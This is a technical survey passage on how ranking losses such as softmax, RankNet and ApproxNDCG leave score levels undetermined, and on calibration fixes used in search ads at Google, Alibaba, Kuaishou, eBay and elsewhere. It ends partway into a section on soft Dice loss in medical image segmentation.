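NDCG compares a document only with others retrieved for the same query, so developers who want to raise it usually train on one query's list at a time. This training doesn't determine how scores should compare across queries. That doesn't matter for a page of search results, but Google's ad auctions need click probabilities. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* that the usual ranking losses leave the overall level of the scores undetermined, so it can keep drifting as long as training continues.

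### Losses that depend only on score differences

Yan and colleagues examined three losses. In the formulas below, sᵢ is the score of document i and yᵢ is its label, which is higher for more relevant documents. RankNet is the pairwise logistic loss, added up over all pairs for a query in which document i is more relevant than document j:

RankNet loss = Σ log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

The softmax loss is listwise. It turns a query's scores into shares that add up to 1, and it is low when the relevant documents have large shares:

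Softmax loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ log[exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)] = Σᵢ yᵢ log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)

ApproxNDCG imitates NDCG itself, with a smooth estimate rᵢ in place of each document's position:

rᵢ = ½ + Σⱼ 1/(1 + exp(β(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

ApproxNDCG loss = −(1/ideal DCG) × Σᵢ (2^yᵢ − 1)/log₂(1 + rᵢ)

A document that scores well above document i adds almost 1 to rᵢ, one that scores well below adds almost 0, and document i itself adds ½. The top document therefore has an rᵢ of about 1, the next about 2, and so on. The number β sets how sharply the estimate changes when two documents swap places.

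In all three formulas, as in the pairwise losses for AUC, scores appear only as differences. Adding the same number to every score for a query therefore leaves the loss unchanged, a property called translation invariance. The loss used to train reward models on pairwise preferences has it too. Log loss on single documents does change when the scores shift, because it compares each score with that document's own label.

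### A different constant for each query

Let qᵢ be the true probability that a user clicks ad i, and let Pᵢ be the ad's softmax share. The expected softmax loss for the query is

−Σᵢ qᵢ log Pᵢ

Since the shares must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when they are proportional to the click probabilities, so that Pᵢ = qᵢ/Σⱼ qⱼ. Taking logarithms gives

sᵢ = log qᵢ + c

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, derive the same result and note that the constant c affects neither the loss nor its gradients. Each query has its own term in the total loss, so c can differ for every query.

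This is a problem for Platt scaling, which applies one map to all scores. Suppose the two ads for one search have click probabilities of 20% and 10%, and the two for another search have 2% and 1%. In both lists the first ad should get a share of two thirds, so scores of 0.69 and 0 minimise the loss for both searches. Platt scaling has to map 0.69 to the same probability in both. If the searches are equally common, the best choice is 11%, which is about half the true rate for the first search and more than five times that for the second. Computing ECE over all searches pooled together would hide this error, because users click 11% of the ads with that score. Yan and colleagues expose it by computing ECE within each search and then averaging.

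In practice the constants are not completely arbitrary, because the same network scores every query and may give a high score to any document that matches its query well. How much the constants vary therefore has to be measured.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement from the AI company Cohere. The researchers had a language model compare documents for the same query and fitted scores to its preferences with a pairwise logistic model. The language model also checked each document against five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it directly answers the query. Predicting these answers by applying one S-shaped curve to the raw scores of all queries gave an ECE of 0.371. Using a separate constant and scale for each query gave 0.017. Fitting a single curve to all queries might have removed part of the error. But the separate constants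 and scales also raised the rank correlation between a query's mean score and its mean grade from human annotators from 0.538 to 0.795. Shifting or stretching all scores by the same amount would not have changed that correlation.

At Allegro, Bajger and colleagues handled the unknown constants by giving the calibration map information about the search as well as the score. Their map is a small neural network whose inputs include the search phrase and the user's device, so it can learn how often people click in each context. It receives no features of individual items, and a training penalty discourages it from lowering the probability as the score rises, so it should preserve the order within each listing.

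### How the level drifts

The loss leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined, and the problem is worse because training can make that level drift. For example, suppose a network's last layer multiplies a single hidden value h by a weight v. For one query, the relevant document has h = 3 and the irrelevant one has h = 2, so with v = 1 their scores are 3 and 2. If training raises v to 1.1 to widen the gap, the scores become 3.3 and 2.2. The gap has grown by 0.1, but the average score has grown by 0.25. Log loss would rise if the average moved too far from the labels, so later training steps would pull it back. A translation-invariant loss doesn't correct this drift because it stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount.

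The side effects could still cancel one another over time. Yan and colleagues argue that in deep networks they usually don't:

1. Developers train on small batches of queries. Even when the model is close to its best total loss, each batch still calls for small changes to the weights.
2. In a nonlinear network, the effect of a change on the scores depends on the current weights. The changes made during one pass through the data therefore need not cancel.
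3. Close to the optimum, whatever remains after a full pass must leave the total loss unchanged. Adding a constant to every score meets this condition.
4. The next pass can add a similar constant, so the average score can move at a steady rate towards plus or minus infinity.

The proof shows that drift is possible and that the loss does not counteract it, but this falls short of their formal proposition that every model trained with such a loss diverges indefinitely. A network that subtracts each query's average score from that query's scores before output is a counterexample, since its average stays at zero under the same losses. Ordinary training also ends, often with shrinking steps. The danger is greatest in ad systems, which keep training on new clicks for months.

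Yan and colleagues observed drift on Istella, a public search dataset. Over 100,000 training steps, the average score moved by amounts on the order of 10 with RankNet, 1,000 with softmax and 10,000 with ApproxNDCG. They report that penalizing large weights, an obvious remedy, did not calibrate the scores and could harm the ranking. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (2024) also describes score drift in ad models trained on a ranking loss alone.

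Very large scores are risky because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) gives the example of scores of 10000.001 and 10000.0, which a later stage may be unable to tell apart. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give a similar example for language models, which use a softmax over all possible next tokens. If one of eleven tokens has a score of 128.5 and the others have 128, its probability is 0.142. Rounding 128.5 down to 128 lowers that probability to 0.091.

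Language models' scores drift in the same way, and Stollenwerk and colleagues trace this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. They correct it by subtracting the average of the output layer's token vectors from each vector after every step, which centres the scores without changing any probability. In tests on models with 16 million to 221 million parameters, this prevented the severe instability that models without it developed at high learning rates. Centring is enough for a language model because its softmax shares are already the probabilities it needs. A search-ad ranker also needs its scores to be at the right level, because an ad's share of a list is not its click probability.

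### Three ways to fix the level during training

Yan and colleagues proposed three repairs that act during training. The simplest is a weighted sum of a ranking loss and a pointwise loss:

Loss = α × ranking loss + (1 − α) × pointwise loss

The pointwise part rises when the scores move away from the labels, which stops the drift. But the two parts can conflict. Log loss is lowest when a score equals the log-odds of a click, and softmax loss is lowest when it equals the log of the click probability plus a constant. For click probabilities of 50% and 10%, the two scores should differ by 2.20 under log loss and by 1.61 under softmax loss. For 2% and 1%, the differences are 0.70 and 0.69, so the conflict almost disappears when clicks are rare. Bai and colleagues later designed a joint loss that avoids the conflict.

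The second repair gives the network two output layers on top of shared hidden layers. Developers train the main output on the pointwise loss and the other on the ranking loss, and discard the ranking output after training. This lets the ranking loss influence the shared layers without setting the level of the main output.

The third repair adds a virtual candidate to every list, with a score fixed at 0 and a small label y₀ that is the same for all queries. In the best solution, each candidate's share is again proportional to its label or probability. A real document has a share proportional to exp(sᵢ), and the virtual one has a share proportional to exp(0) = 1. Dividing one by the other gives exp(sᵢ) = qᵢ/y₀, or

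qᵢ = y₀ × exp(sᵢ)

With y₀ = 0.01, the ads with click probabilities of 20% and 10% should score 3.00 and 2.30, and those with 2% and 1% should score 0.69 and 0. The two searches no longer get the same scores, because the model has to compare every ad with the same fixed candidate.

### Tests on public search data

Web30K has 31,531 queries with about 119 documents each, and Istella has 33,018 queries with about 316 each. Documents are graded from 0 to 4. To test probabilities, Yan and colleagues counted every document graded above 0 as relevant, which is 48.6% of documents in Web30K and 3.7% in Istella. They used the same small network architecture throughout and measured ranking by NDCG@10, which is NDCG over the first ten results.

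| Method | Web30K NDCG@10 | Web30K ECE | Istella NDCG@10 | Istella ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise logistic | 0.457 | 0.114 | 0.638 | 0.018 |
| Softmax | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.596 |
| Softmax with Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.698 | 0.024 |
| Weighted sum | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.686 | 0.021 |
| Second output layer | 0.495 | 0.127 | 0.662 | 0.023 |
| Virtual candidate | 0.501 | 0.160 | 0.698 | 0.023 |

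Softmax ranked better than the pointwise model on both datasets, but its raw probabilities were useless. Platt scaling removed most of its calibration error but still left it worse calibrated than the pointwise model. On Web30K, softmax had an ECE of 0.149 after scaling, compared with 0.114 for the pointwise model, and this gap probably understates how much worse softmax is. The ECE there uses ten bins per query, or about 12 documents per bin. If each of 12 documents has a 50% chance of being relevant, the observed share will differ from 50% by an average of 11 percentage points by chance. Much of the pointwise model's 0.114 may therefore be noise.

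Softmax's ranking advantage is less clear than it looks in the table. Its NDCG is exactly the same in this test as in a second one, where the models had to predict the original grades, so it apparently trained on those grades in both. The pointwise logistic model had only relevant-or-not labels. In the second test, a pointwise model trained on the full grades reached an NDCG of 0.496 on Web30K and 0.679 on Istella, which closes most of the gap. Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with relevant-or-not labels for every method. Softmax then ranked slightly worse than log loss on Web30K (0.458 against 0.463), but still better on Istella (0.684 against 0.656) and on a third dataset from Yahoo (0.699 against 0.685). They chose the softmax models by NDCG and the pointwise ones by log loss, which somewhat favored softmax in ranking. Softmax's calibration was again very poor on Web30K, with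 an ECE of 0.550 against 0.122 for log loss.

The virtual-candidate method had the highest NDCG in all four comparisons (two tests on each of two datasets), though its lead over plain softmax was tiny. Yan and colleagues conclude that it tends to rank best and is as well calibrated as the pointwise models, but the pointwise models had a lower ECE in all four comparisons. On Web30K, it was worse calibrated than even softmax with Platt scaling, with an ECE of 0.160 against 0.149 in the first test and 0.225 against 0.208 in the second.

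The loss formula suggests that this is because the virtual candidate carries almost no weight. Its label is about 0.01, while a typical Web30K query has 58 relevant documents. Near the optimum, adding 1 to every score multiplies every predicted probability by 2.7 but raises the loss for the query by only about 0.004. The same shift would raise ordinary log loss, summed over the list, by roughly 10. The virtual candidate can stop scores from drifting endlessly, but it pulls them only very weakly towards the right level.

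The weighted sum did poorly on Istella's original grades, where its mean squared error was 0.278, about twice that of softmax with Platt scaling (0.137). If the test documents resemble the whole dataset, giving every document the average grade would produce a lower error, about 0.245. No single repair matched or beat softmax with Platt scaling on both ranking and calibration in all four comparisons.

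### Five months of Google ads

The strongest case for repairing the loss itself comes from Google's search ads. The production model used log loss and trained continually on users' clicks. Yan and colleagues changed only the loss and trained each version on five months of data. With softmax alone, the average predicted click rate was 99.6% lower than the production model's, and AUC, computed within each query, was 1.8% lower. Platt scaling restored the average prediction but not AUC, because it doesn't change the order of the ads. The weighted sum kept the average prediction unchanged and raised AUC by 0.9%. An increase of 0.5% matters a great deal to Google's business, and Google put the weighted sum into production. The researchers lacked the resources to test the other two repairs on ads.

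They attribute the fall in AUC to instability after long training. If the drift was the same for all ads, though, rounding errors are an unlikely cause. When click rates are low, cutting the predicted rate by 99.6% subtracts about 5.5 from every score, which is too small a shift for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic to disturb the order of the ads. Drift that varied greatly between ads could have lowered AUC more.

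Softmax may also have ranked badly because it ignores lists without clicks. When every yᵢ is 0, the softmax loss is 0 whatever the scores are, so the model learns nothing from these lists. Log loss and the weighted sum both use them. If many searches in the data ended without a click on an ad, this could explain part of the difference between softmax and the other two losses. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the other one.

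The calibration test was also weak. It checked only the average predicted click rate, so a model that gave every ad the same average rate would have passed. The ad results are therefore good evidence that softmax alone is unusable in such a system and that the weighted sum ranks better than log loss, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of individual click predictions.

### Text rankers built on language models

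The public tests from 2022 used small networks and precomputed numerical features. Many newer rankers are language models that process the text of the query and document, and they also have calibration problems. LinkedIn's engineers partly blame the training losses for their language-model ranker's miscalibrated scores. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a correction layer that, like Allegro's, uses context as well as the score.

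The virtual-candidate method transferred poorly to text. In *Explain then Rank*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used it to fine-tune monoBERT, a ranker based on the language model BERT. They tested it on data from TREC, an evaluation programme in which human assessors grade search results. NDCG over the full list fell from 0.799 to 0.776, while ECE improved from 0.320 to 0.221. Platt scaling on the original monoBERT gave an ECE of 0.125 without changing the ranking. The loss function may not be the main reason for the poor result, because Yu and colleagues had only 97 training queries, compared with almost 19,000 in Web30K, and memory limits forced them to leave out most of the irrelevant documents.

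They also warn that a low ECE means little on such data, where 58% of the documents have the lowest grade. When they gave each grade equal weight in the average error, the virtual-candidate version did slightly better than Platt scaling (1.093 against 1.141). Their own method outperformed both approaches on this measure and on plain ECE. In their method, a larger language model wrote several explanations of why a document was or wasn't relevant, and a BERT model scored the combined explanations instead of the document. Its ECE was 0.067 and its NDCG was 0.815.

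The weighted sum has worked better. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers*, measured ECEs between 0.22 and 0.51 for five published rankers built on Qwen language models. They trained their own ranker from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a ranking loss plus log loss on yes-or-no labels. It ranked as well as the best of the five and had an ECE of 0.111. The published rankers' training recipes are undisclosed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in ECE came from the loss.

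Platt scaling again depended on a close match between the calibration data and the data it was applied to. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted it on a dataset with about one relevant passage per query and applied it to TREC queries, which have many more. The ECE of their own ranker rose from 0.111 to 0.231. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, had more success with more closely matched data. They tested seven uncalibrated models that score text for relevance, not all of them trained as rankers. A Platt map fitted on 2019 TREC judgments lowered the ECE of all seven on the 2021 data, in one case from 0.503 to 0.108. On four datasets from other domains, the same map raised the average ECE of three of the five models tested.

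## Click prediction: training for order and probability together

An advertising system needs one model that can both rank ads and predict their click probabilities. Google partly achieved this by training a model on a weighted sum of log loss and a ranking loss. Whether the two aims conflict depends on the choice of ranking loss, how users click, and how rare clicks are.

### Winners and prices in an ad auction

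When advertisers pay per click, an ad earns money only if the user clicks on it, so ad auctions multiply click probability by bid. *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker* (Hallman, 2026) explains that eBay ranks ads in a similar way, by the probability of a sale times the revenue per sale.

Suppose ad A has a true click probability of 4% and a bid of $1.50, and ad B has 2% and $2.50. Showing A is worth 6 cents and B 5 cents, so A should win. Under a common pricing rule, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. This is the runner-up's value divided by the winner's click probability, or 5 cents / 0.04 = $1.25. The table shows the effect of various prediction errors.

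| Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Winner | Price per click | True expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | A | $1.25 | 5.0 cents |
| 8% | 4% | A | $1.25 | 5.0 cents |
| 5% | 2% | A | $1.00 | 4.0 cents |
| 4% | 2.2% | A | $1.38 | 5.5 cents |
| 4% | 3% | B | $2.00 | 4.0 cents |

Every row has the two click probabilities in the right order, but an error in one prediction can still change the winner, or change only the price. In the fourth row, A's advertiser pays too much because the model overstates B's click probability. Doubling both predictions changes neither the winner nor the price, because the common factor cancels. The overall level of the predictions matters when the system compares an ad with something outside the auction, such as a minimum price or an ordinary search result.

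### When the two losses disagree

Log loss and softmax loss are minimized by different gaps between scores, so training on their sum is a compromise. For two ads with click probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the best gap is log(0.5/0.5) − log(0.2/0.8) = 1.39 under log loss and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 under softmax loss.

If a developer adds the two losses with equal weight, the sum is lowest at predictions of about 0.473 and 0.227. The first is too low and the second too high, but they add up to 0.7 because only log loss affects the overall level. The errors therefore cancel in the average prediction, which is all that Yan and colleagues checked when they measured calibration on Google's ads.

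The pairwise logistic loss need not conflict with log loss. If the two clicks are independent, the score difference that minimizes it is the difference in log-odds, again 1.39. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking*, state a theorem that the two losses have different optimal solutions, but their proof uses the wrong target for the pair. It uses the probability that a user clicks the first ad and not the second, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But the loss uses only pairs with exactly one click, which occur with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The correct target is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which has log-odds of 1.39.

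The result depends on the clicks being independent. If users never click more than one ad in a list, the first ad gets the click in 0.5/0.7 = 71% of the usable pairs. The best difference is then 0.92, as with softmax loss, and the conflict returns.

### Putting probabilities into the listwise loss

Bai and colleagues removed the conflict by changing the listwise loss. A model trained on log loss turns each score into a probability with the sigmoid function, pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢ)). They used these probabilities in the softmax loss in place of exp(sᵢ):

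List term = −(1/C) Σᵢ yᵢ log(pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ)

C is the number of clicks in the list. The list term is lowest when each ad's share of the total predicted probability equals its share of the total true probability. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which also makes the shares equal, so one set of scores minimises both. For the two ads, predictions of 0.5 and 0.2 give the first a share of 0.714. Predictions of 0.25 and 0.10 give the same share, so log loss has to set their overall level.

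This guarantee applies to a model flexible enough to give every item its true probability. When the model or data is limited, improving one term can still worsen the other. Bai and colleagues also tested both combinations in the experiments that compared softmax with log loss.

| Training loss | Web30K NDCG@10 | Web30K log loss | Yahoo NDCG@10 | Yahoo log loss | Istella NDCG@10 | Istella log loss |
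|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.685 | 0.430 | 0.656 | 0.061 |
| Log loss + softmax | 0.467 | 0.624 | 0.701 | 0.463 | 0.686 | 0.064 |
| Log loss + list term | 0.468 | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.063 |

The new combination beat the simple sum on both measures on all three datasets. It also ranked better than the model trained on log loss alone, though its log loss was slightly higher on Web30K and Istella. The joint models, like the softmax ones, were chosen by NDCG, which may explain part of the difference in log loss.

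Results were similar on YouTube's search data. Compared with training on log loss alone, the simple sum raised NDCG@10 by 0.15% but increased log loss by 0.13%. The new combination raised NDCG@10 by 0.13% and increased log loss by only 0.03%, and YouTube put it into production.

Bajger and colleagues had less success with this loss at Allegro. Models trained on it had a calibration error of about 0.038, averaged over device types, compared with 0.0021 for a ranker corrected afterwards by their calibration map, MLPlatt. The list term is probably not the main cause of the error, which was still 0.0376 when that term had a weight of only 0.001 and log loss had nearly all the remaining weight.

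### Alibaba's two scores per ad

Softmax loss also ignores lists without clicks. Sheng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, address both this and the conflict with log loss through a method called JRC, which Alibaba uses for display ads. The model gives each ad a click score t₁ and a non-click score t₀, and the predicted click probability depends on the difference:

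p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t₁ − t₀)))

Training applies log loss to p and adds a listwise loss with two parts. For a clicked ad, a softmax compares its click score with the click scores of the other ads in the list. For an unclicked ad, a softmax does the same with non-click scores, so lists without clicks also contribute to the listwise loss.

Sheng and colleagues say the extra score eases the conflict. In the ideal case, it removes the conflict. The listwise loss is lowest when each click score t₁ is log q plus a constant and each non-click score t₀ is log(1 − q) plus another constant. If two ads have click probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the first ad's click score should be log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 higher than the second's, and its non-click score should be log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 lower. The first ad's t₁ − t₀ is then 0.92 + 0.47 = 1.39 higher, as log loss requires.

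On public data from Taobao, an Alibaba shopping site, JRC raised AUC from 0.872 to 0.877 and lowered ECE from 0.022 to 0.012 compared with training on log loss alone. On Avazu, a public dataset of mobile ads, JRC improved AUC and log loss but raised ECE from 0.0042 to 0.0065.

On Alibaba's own ad data, the results depended on which ads the listwise loss compared. When each list held the ads that one user saw within about ten minutes, AUC within each user rose from 0.664 to 0.671 and ECE fell from 0.0021 to 0.0018. When each list held everything in a training batch, AUC hardly improved and ECE rose to 0.0029. The better version still predicted 9.8% more clicks than occurred, compared with 11.6% more for a model trained with log loss alone.

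### Kuaishou's stored scores

Listwise and pairwise losses normally require all the items from one search to be in the same training batch, so developers can't shuffle items individually to reduce overfitting. Zhang and colleagues designed SBCR, the self-boosted method, to avoid this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app.

When Kuaishou's server answers a search, it stores the scores of all the videos in the list, and later the user's clicks. Each training example then carries this stored information, so the loss can compare the current model's score for one video with the older model's scores for the others. For a clicked video with score s, the loss is

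Σ log(1 + exp(s̃ⱼ − s))

where the sum runs over the unclicked videos and s̃ⱼ is the stored score of video j. For an unclicked video, the loss compares it with the clicked ones in the same way. If the older model gave an unclicked video a high score, the loss is larger, and training raises the clicked video's score more strongly.

SBCR also has a calibration map, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals and rises in a straight line within each. A small network sets how much the map rises in each interval, using features of the user and the search but not of the video, so all videos in a search share the same map and keep their order. The map trains on log loss without changing the ranker.

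Zhang and colleagues compared the main methods on Kuaishou's data, with 1.88 billion training examples.

| Method | NDCG@10 | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.7269 | 0.5612 | 0.0047 |
| RankNet | 0.7297 | 2.7337 | 0.5438 |
| Log loss + RankNet | 0.7279 | 0.5623 | 0.0057 |
| Log loss + softmax | 0.7282 | 0.5621 | 0.0065 |
| JRC | 0.7293 | 0.5619 | 0.0049 |
| Log loss + list term of Bai and colleagues | 0.7298 | 0.5615 | 0.0044 |
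| SBCR | 0.7315 | 0.5610 | 0.0045 |

JRC and Bai and colleagues' list term beat both simple sums on all three measures, as the theory suggests. The sum with RankNet did no better than log loss on calibration, perhaps because clicks within one search are not independent.

SBCR's advantage in ranking comes from the stored-score loss, since its map doesn't change the order. Its ECE was 0.0056 without the map, 0.0051 with Platt scaling instead, and 0.0045 with the map. The loss introduced better shuffling and extra attention to the older model's mistakes at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which of them improved the ranking.

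### A ranking loss that improves probabilities

The strongest evidence that training for order and training for probability don't always conflict comes from ads with few clicks. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback*, by Lin, Pan and colleagues at Tencent, reports that adding the RankNet ranking loss to log loss can lower log loss itself.

The experiments used Criteo, a public ad dataset, and gave each click a weight of 0.1 to simulate a click rate of 3.3%. Adding the RankNet ranking loss lowered test log loss from 0.12152 to 0.12131 and raised AUC from 0.8132 to 0.8140. The reduction in log loss grew from 0.045% to 0.168% as the weight on clicks fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Log loss also fell on the training data, so the ranking loss helped the model fit the data, apart from any effect on overfitting.

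Lin and colleagues attribute this to small gradients. The gradient of log loss with respect to an unclicked ad's score equals the ad's predicted click probability, so a prediction of 1% gives a gradient of only 0.01. If RankNet compares this ad with a clicked one predicted at 3%, with scores of −4.60 and −3.48, the gradient for the unclicked ad is 1/(1 + exp(1.12)) = 0.25, about 25 times as large.

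Small gradients may slow training, though they are expected at the optimum, where many small gradients from unclicked ads balance a few large ones from clicked ads. Lin and colleagues found that a version of focal loss, which gives more weight to unclicked ads with high predictions, also improved the results. Discarding some unclicked ads, which raises the predicted click rate and therefore the gradients, made both AUC and log loss worse, even after isotonic regression. That test is less informative because it also removes training data.

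They also argue that log loss and RankNet are compatible because both raise the scores of clicked ads and lower those of unclicked ones. Softmax loss does this too, so it doesn't prove that the first two share an optimum. A better reason to think they are compatible is that the RankNet pairs come from the whole training batch, so most pairs involve different users, whose clicks should be close to independent.

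Better ranking alone could lower log loss, but there is also some evidence of better calibration. When Lin and colleagues grouped ads by predicted click rate, models trained on log loss alone predicted rates that were too low in the lower groups and too high in the upper ones. The combined loss reduced both errors, on Criteo and in Tencent's ad system. However, increasing the weight on RankNet eventually made both AUC and log loss worse.

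### Calibration maps that use context

A developer can also keep the ranker as it is and calibrate its scores afterwards. A single curve fails when errors differ between groups of users, just as it does when they differ between searches. Pan, Ao and colleagues (2020), in *Field-aware Calibration*, measure such errors by grouping cases by a feature, or "field", instead of by prediction:

Field-level error = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |observed frequency − mean prediction|

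They describe a loan model with a high AUC that overestimated defaults in some US states and underestimated them in others. Unlike ECE, the field-level error also detects when a model predicts the average rate for everyone, if the actual rates differ between groups.

Some maps are more flexible but still use only the score. Gaussian scaling, which Kweon, Kang and Yu designed for personalised rankers, assumes that the scores of clicked and unclicked items each follow a bell curve. If the curves have equal widths, the log-odds of a click are a linear function of the score, as in Platt scaling. Otherwise the log-odds also include a squared term, and the map must be constrained so that they rise with the score.

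In *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared such maps with ones that also use other features. On Avazu, the raw predictions had an ECE of 0.0413. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.0109, Gaussian scaling to 0.0095, isotonic regression to 0.0088, SBCR's map to 0.0051, and their own monotonic calibrator to 0.0033.

Their calibrator uses a neural network to compute the slope of the map. The network's output is always positive, so adding up the slope from a fixed starting point to the ranker's score gives a function that increases with the score. The training loss is log loss plus a penalty on the squared gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin.

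The calibrator's output depends on the features as well as the ranker's score, so it preserves the ranker's order only among cases with identical features. On Avazu, it raised AUC from 0.741 to 0.752, which a strictly increasing function of the score alone could not do. The calibrator is therefore partly a second click model, trained on more recent data than the ranker. Some of its gain in calibration may come from this extra training.

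MLPlatt, by contrast, uses no features of individual items. On data from 200 million Allegro listings, it lowered the calibration error averaged over devices to 0.0021, compared with 0.0277 for Platt scaling and 0.0263 for isotonic regression. NDCG stayed at 0.508, but AUC rose from 0.567 to 0.635. AUC also compares items from different listings, so it can rise even when the order within every listing stays the same.

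Bajger and colleagues checked 100,000 listings and found that MLPlatt's map noticeably changed the order in 2.2% of them without the penalty for reversing items, and in 0.00% with the penalty at full strength. On AliExpress data with only eight context features, MLPlatt's advantage over Platt scaling was smaller (0.0028 against 0.0056).

### Feeding a rank into a click model

eBay already had a pairwise model that ordered the items within a search well. But its scores meant different things in different searches, and its AUC over all searches was more than 10% below that of eBay's pointwise model. Hallman combined the two in a reranker for the top 100 or so items:

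log-odds(final) = α × log-odds(pointwise) + βᵣ

Here r is the item's position in the pairwise model's order, and each position up to 20 has its own adjustment βᵣ. For example, if α is 1 and the adjustment for first place is 0.3, a sale probability of 2% becomes 2.7%. Retraining the pairwise model can shift all its scores, but the positions should change much less.

Hallman fitted the reranker with log loss. In offline tests, it raised AUC by 0.27% over the pointwise model, but the average percentage error in its probabilities was about 35% higher. Hallman considers eBay's previous formula the relevant comparison, because its scores were not probabilities. The result still shows that calibration can worsen as ranking improves, even when the last step is trained on log loss.

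### Live tests

Several of these methods improved results when companies tried them on real users.

| System | New method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube search | Log loss + list term | Log loss | Search click rate +0.66%, abandoned searches −0.31% |
| Alibaba ads | JRC | Log loss | Click rate +4.4%, revenue per thousand displays +2.4% |
| Kuaishou search | Log loss + list term | Log loss | Click rate +1.01%, time spent +0.14% |
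| Kuaishou search | SBCR | Log loss | Click rate +4.81%, time spent +0.85% |
| WeChat Moments ads (Tencent) | Log loss + RankNet | Log loss | Click rate +0.16%, value of sales +0.70% |
| Kuaishou search | Monotonic calibrator | Smoothed isotonic regression | Click rate +0.17%, watch time +0.41% |
| eBay ads | Reranker and updated pointwise model | Previous formula | Ad revenue +1.52%, ranking quality +0.47% |

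In a separate eBay test, ranking by the updated pointwise model without the reranker raised ad revenue by 1.35% but lowered ranking quality by 1.10%. This suggests that the reranker helped users, although the two tests ran for different lengths of time.

The live tests are better evidence about ranking than about calibration, because every new method could change the order of the items, and a better order can bring more clicks by itself. Even the test of the monotonic calibrator doesn't isolate calibration. Kuaishou combines predictions of clicks and two kinds of viewing into one ranking score, so changing any one prediction can change which videos users see first.

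In Alibaba's test, revenue per thousand displays rose by less than the click rate, so revenue per click fell by about 2%. JRC may have given higher ranks to cheaper ads that attract more clicks, or its different probability estimates may have lowered the auction prices.

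## F1 and Dice: overconfident medical image segmentation

In medical image segmentation, a model predicts whether each pixel of a scan belongs to a tumour or organ. Researchers usually judge the result by Dice, which is F1 applied to pixels, and often train on a smooth version of it. A surgeon deciding how much tissue to remove needs to know how likely each pixel near the border is to be tumour. Networks trained on Dice estimate these probabilities poorly, because they give almost every pixel a value near 0 or 1.

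### Why the best cut-off is half the best F1

A developer whose model gives calibrated probabilities can get a high F1 without distorting them. Lipton and colleagues proved that setting the cut-off at half the highest achievable F1 is enough.

Marking one more case as positive adds 1 to the denominator of F1. If the case has probability q, it also adds 2q to the numerator on average. In a large batch, this raises F1 whenever 2q/1 is greater than the current F1, or

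q > F1/2

Lipton and colleagues use a case with a 10% probability of being positive to show how much the batch matters. If no other case in the batch is as likely to be positive, the model should mark it positive. But if the batch contains many cases with a probability of 50%, marking those positive gives an F1 of 2/3. The cut-off is then half of that, 1/3, so the model should mark the 10% case negative.

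A model that predicts the base rate as the probability for every case gets its best F1 by marking every case positive, however rare positives are. Lipton and colleagues discuss a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If the system has lost the information it needs to recognise rare terms, maximising the average F1 over terms makes it attach those terms to a great many articles.

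### The soft Dice loss

Moving the cut-off works after training. In segmentation, developers more often build the metric into training and leave the cut-off at 0.5. Their surrogate is the soft Dice loss, which puts the predicted probability pᵢ of each pixel in place of the yes-or-no decision:

Soft Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ pᵢyᵢ / (Σ pᵢ + Σ yᵢ)

The label yᵢ is 1 for a lesion pixel and 0 for background. Developers usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

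Dice loss is popular because lesions are often very small. In the brain scans used in *Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026), tumours fill 0.17% of the volume on average. A network that marks no tumour at all labels about 99.83% of the pixels correctly and can also have a low log loss (called cross-entropy in image research). Its Dice score is 0, because Dice gives no credit for correctly labelled background.

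### Where the two losses settle

Lux and colleagues explain the overconfidence by looking at how training changes each pixel's score, from which the network computes p with the sigmoid function. Let D be the current soft Dice value, 2Σpᵢyᵢ/(Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ), and let T be its denominator. Differentiating the loss gives the size of the push on each score:

Lesion pixel, upward: p(1 − p)(2 − D)/T

Background pixel, downward: p(1 − p)D/T

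Early in training, when D might be 0.1, the push on a lesion pixel is 19 times as strong as on a background pixel with the same probability. This stops the background from outweighing a small lesion. When D reaches 0.8, the ratio has fallen to 1.5.

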